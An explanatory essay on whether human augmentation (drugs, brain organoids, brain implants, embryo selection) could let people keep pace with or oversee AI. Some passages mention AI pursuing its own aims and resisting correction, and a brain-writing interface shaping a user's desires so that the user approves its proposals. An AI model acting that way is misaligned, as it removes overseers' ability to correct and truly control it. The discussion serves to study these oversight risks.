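Drugs act within hours but have small effects. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues combined trials of stimulants in healthy adults and found an average improvement on mental tests of 0.12 standard deviations for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate (Ritalin). On an IQ test, that would be two or three points. The effect lasts only as long as the drug, and higher doses cause more side effects, while the gains do not keep growing with the dose. Weak electric currents applied through the scalp have given inconsistent results in healthy people.

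Brain organoids are small pieces of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares three ways of extending the brain: a machine interface, added organoid tissue, and both together. The comparison is a mathematical model and includes no measurements of people or tissue.

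Kitamura assumes that a person's consent is authentic only if the brain itself does the thinking that decides it. A brain connected to a machine can process more information in total, but the person can still evaluate only as much as the brain can handle. If AI keeps improving exponentially, it will eventually pass this limit. Organoids would raise the limit in the model because they count as part of the brain, but Kitamura assumes that adding more tissue increases the risk of changing who the person is.

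Combining organoids with a machine takes less tissue than using organoids alone, because the machine supplies part of the extra capacity, and this lowers the risk to identity. Kitamura concludes that the combination can adapt to improving AI while keeping the risk under control. But in the model, consent can keep pace with AI only if the tissue keeps growing, which increases the risk. The model also assumes that scientists could add tissue without limit, which an experiment would have to show.

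### The cyborg horse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, doubt that any of these methods could keep people level with it. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of their 2025 book, compares augmented people to a cyborg horse built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. A horse full of machinery might in principle be as fast as a racing car, but engineers would have learned to build the car long before the horse, even if they had started work on the horse two to twenty years before the first mass-market car.

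The analogy is partly about where implants are starting from. They still help paralysed people do what healthy people already do faster with their hands and voices. Yudkowsky and Soares write that keyboards and screens are hard to beat. The speeds in the table support this claim, but they are for today's implants and don't rule out a new method that works much better.

The strongest part of the argument from this analogy is the speed of improvement, because keeping pace with AI depends on it. Developers can train, test and copy a new AI model in months. Surgeons have to implant each device in a living person, and Neuralink's trial follows participants for a year to check for harm. Engineers can also replace an AI system's whole design, whereas an implant has to work with the brain its user already has.

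Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AI could use the same improvements. If an implant let a person operate ten computers at once, they write, an AI might operate a million, ten thousand times faster. These numbers are illustrative, but AI does have an advantage here because it can already exchange data with computers directly. A better interface would remove a disadvantage that only people have. They add in a footnote that if scientists began to understand how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might use the discovery before biologists could finish working on augmentation.

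The analogy with horses and cars shows at most that augmented people would still be less capable than AI. A driver can steer a car without being able to run as fast, so whether people would also lose control depends on whether AI, unlike a car, would pursue its own aims and resist correction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue elsewhere in their book that it would.

### Why augmentation might still help

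AI could speed up augmentation itself. OpenAI plans to provide Merge Labs with AI models for research in neuroscience and bioengineering, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman*. Better software has probably already helped make speech implants more accurate. If AI systems could simulate the brain well enough to replace some experiments, implants might improve faster than they have in the past. But the same systems could also speed up AI research, which doesn't have to wait for surgery, clinical trials or children growing up. Augmentation would gain on AI only if these systems sped it up more than they sped up AI research.

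Human overseers may not need to match the AI they supervise, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A modest improvement in an overseer's ability might let them catch faults they would otherwise miss, which is a better reason to pursue augmentation than the hope of matching AI. The value of augmentation here depends on how much extra ability an overseer needs to find one more serious fault, and no trial of an implant, drug or embryo test has measured this. An AI assistant might help the overseer more cheaply, but people would then have to trust the assistant.

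Yudkowsky and Soares themselves favour augmentation. They think smarter people might find a way out of the danger, provided the world halts AI research and development in the meantime. If machine ability stopped growing, even slow improvements in people would narrow the gap. The two decades that embryo selection needs would also be less of an obstacle, since a 25-year halt could give one generation of selected children time to grow up and begin doing research.

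But ordinary people would have to agree on the halt and enforce it for all that time, without the help of the smarter people it was meant to produce. Governments that could do this would already have a good deal of control over AI. The new generation also might not use its greater intelligence to make AI safe. Some might prefer to restart the race, particularly if their country had more augmented researchers than its rivals.

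Augmentation could also give a small group more power over everyone else. Rich parents might be the first to use embryo selection, and a company might offer its best implants only to its staff.

### Would a merged person be in control?

Neuralink has already connected a participant's implant to Grok, the AI made by another of Musk's companies. The participant can give Grok instructions by trying to speak, and Grok carries them out on a computer. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), the system is a prototype tested with one person, and Neuralink has not published figures on its accuracy or reliability.

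The brain interface helps the participant a great deal, because he can't speak or type and it lets him use an AI agent. It doesn't give him more control over the agent than a healthy person with a keyboard has. He can set the agent's task, but he still has to notice when it does something else and be able to stop it.

Errors in reading the brain could also reduce his control. If 5.8 per cent of words are wrong and the errors are independent, a ten-word instruction has only a 55 per cent chance of being entirely correct. Many mistakes would be harmless, but losing the word "don't" could reverse the meaning. A system can ask the user to confirm each instruction, but this gives up some of the speed that the implant was meant to provide.

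As AI predicts more of what people mean, users may find it harder to tell whether an instruction was their own idea or the AI's. Suppose an implant detects that its user is thinking about cancelling a meeting and drafts the cancellation. The user finds it sensible and approves it. If the user was only weighing the idea, the software has turned a passing thought into a decision. The raters in the October oversight study showed a similar weakness when they adopted the AI's suggestions, though they had no implants and could take their time.

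An interface that also wrote to the brain would raise a harder problem, because someone who controls an AI system has to be able to reject its proposals. If the system could change the person's mood, attention or desires, it could make those proposals more attractive. The person's approval would then no longer be good evidence that they were in charge, even if they felt completely in control, so an outside observer would need some way to compare their decisions with and without the connection.

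The company that makes the interface would also have power over the user. It could change the software, raise the price or stop supporting the device. Patients with eye implants have already lost support for the hardware in their eyes because the main companies that made it went out of business.
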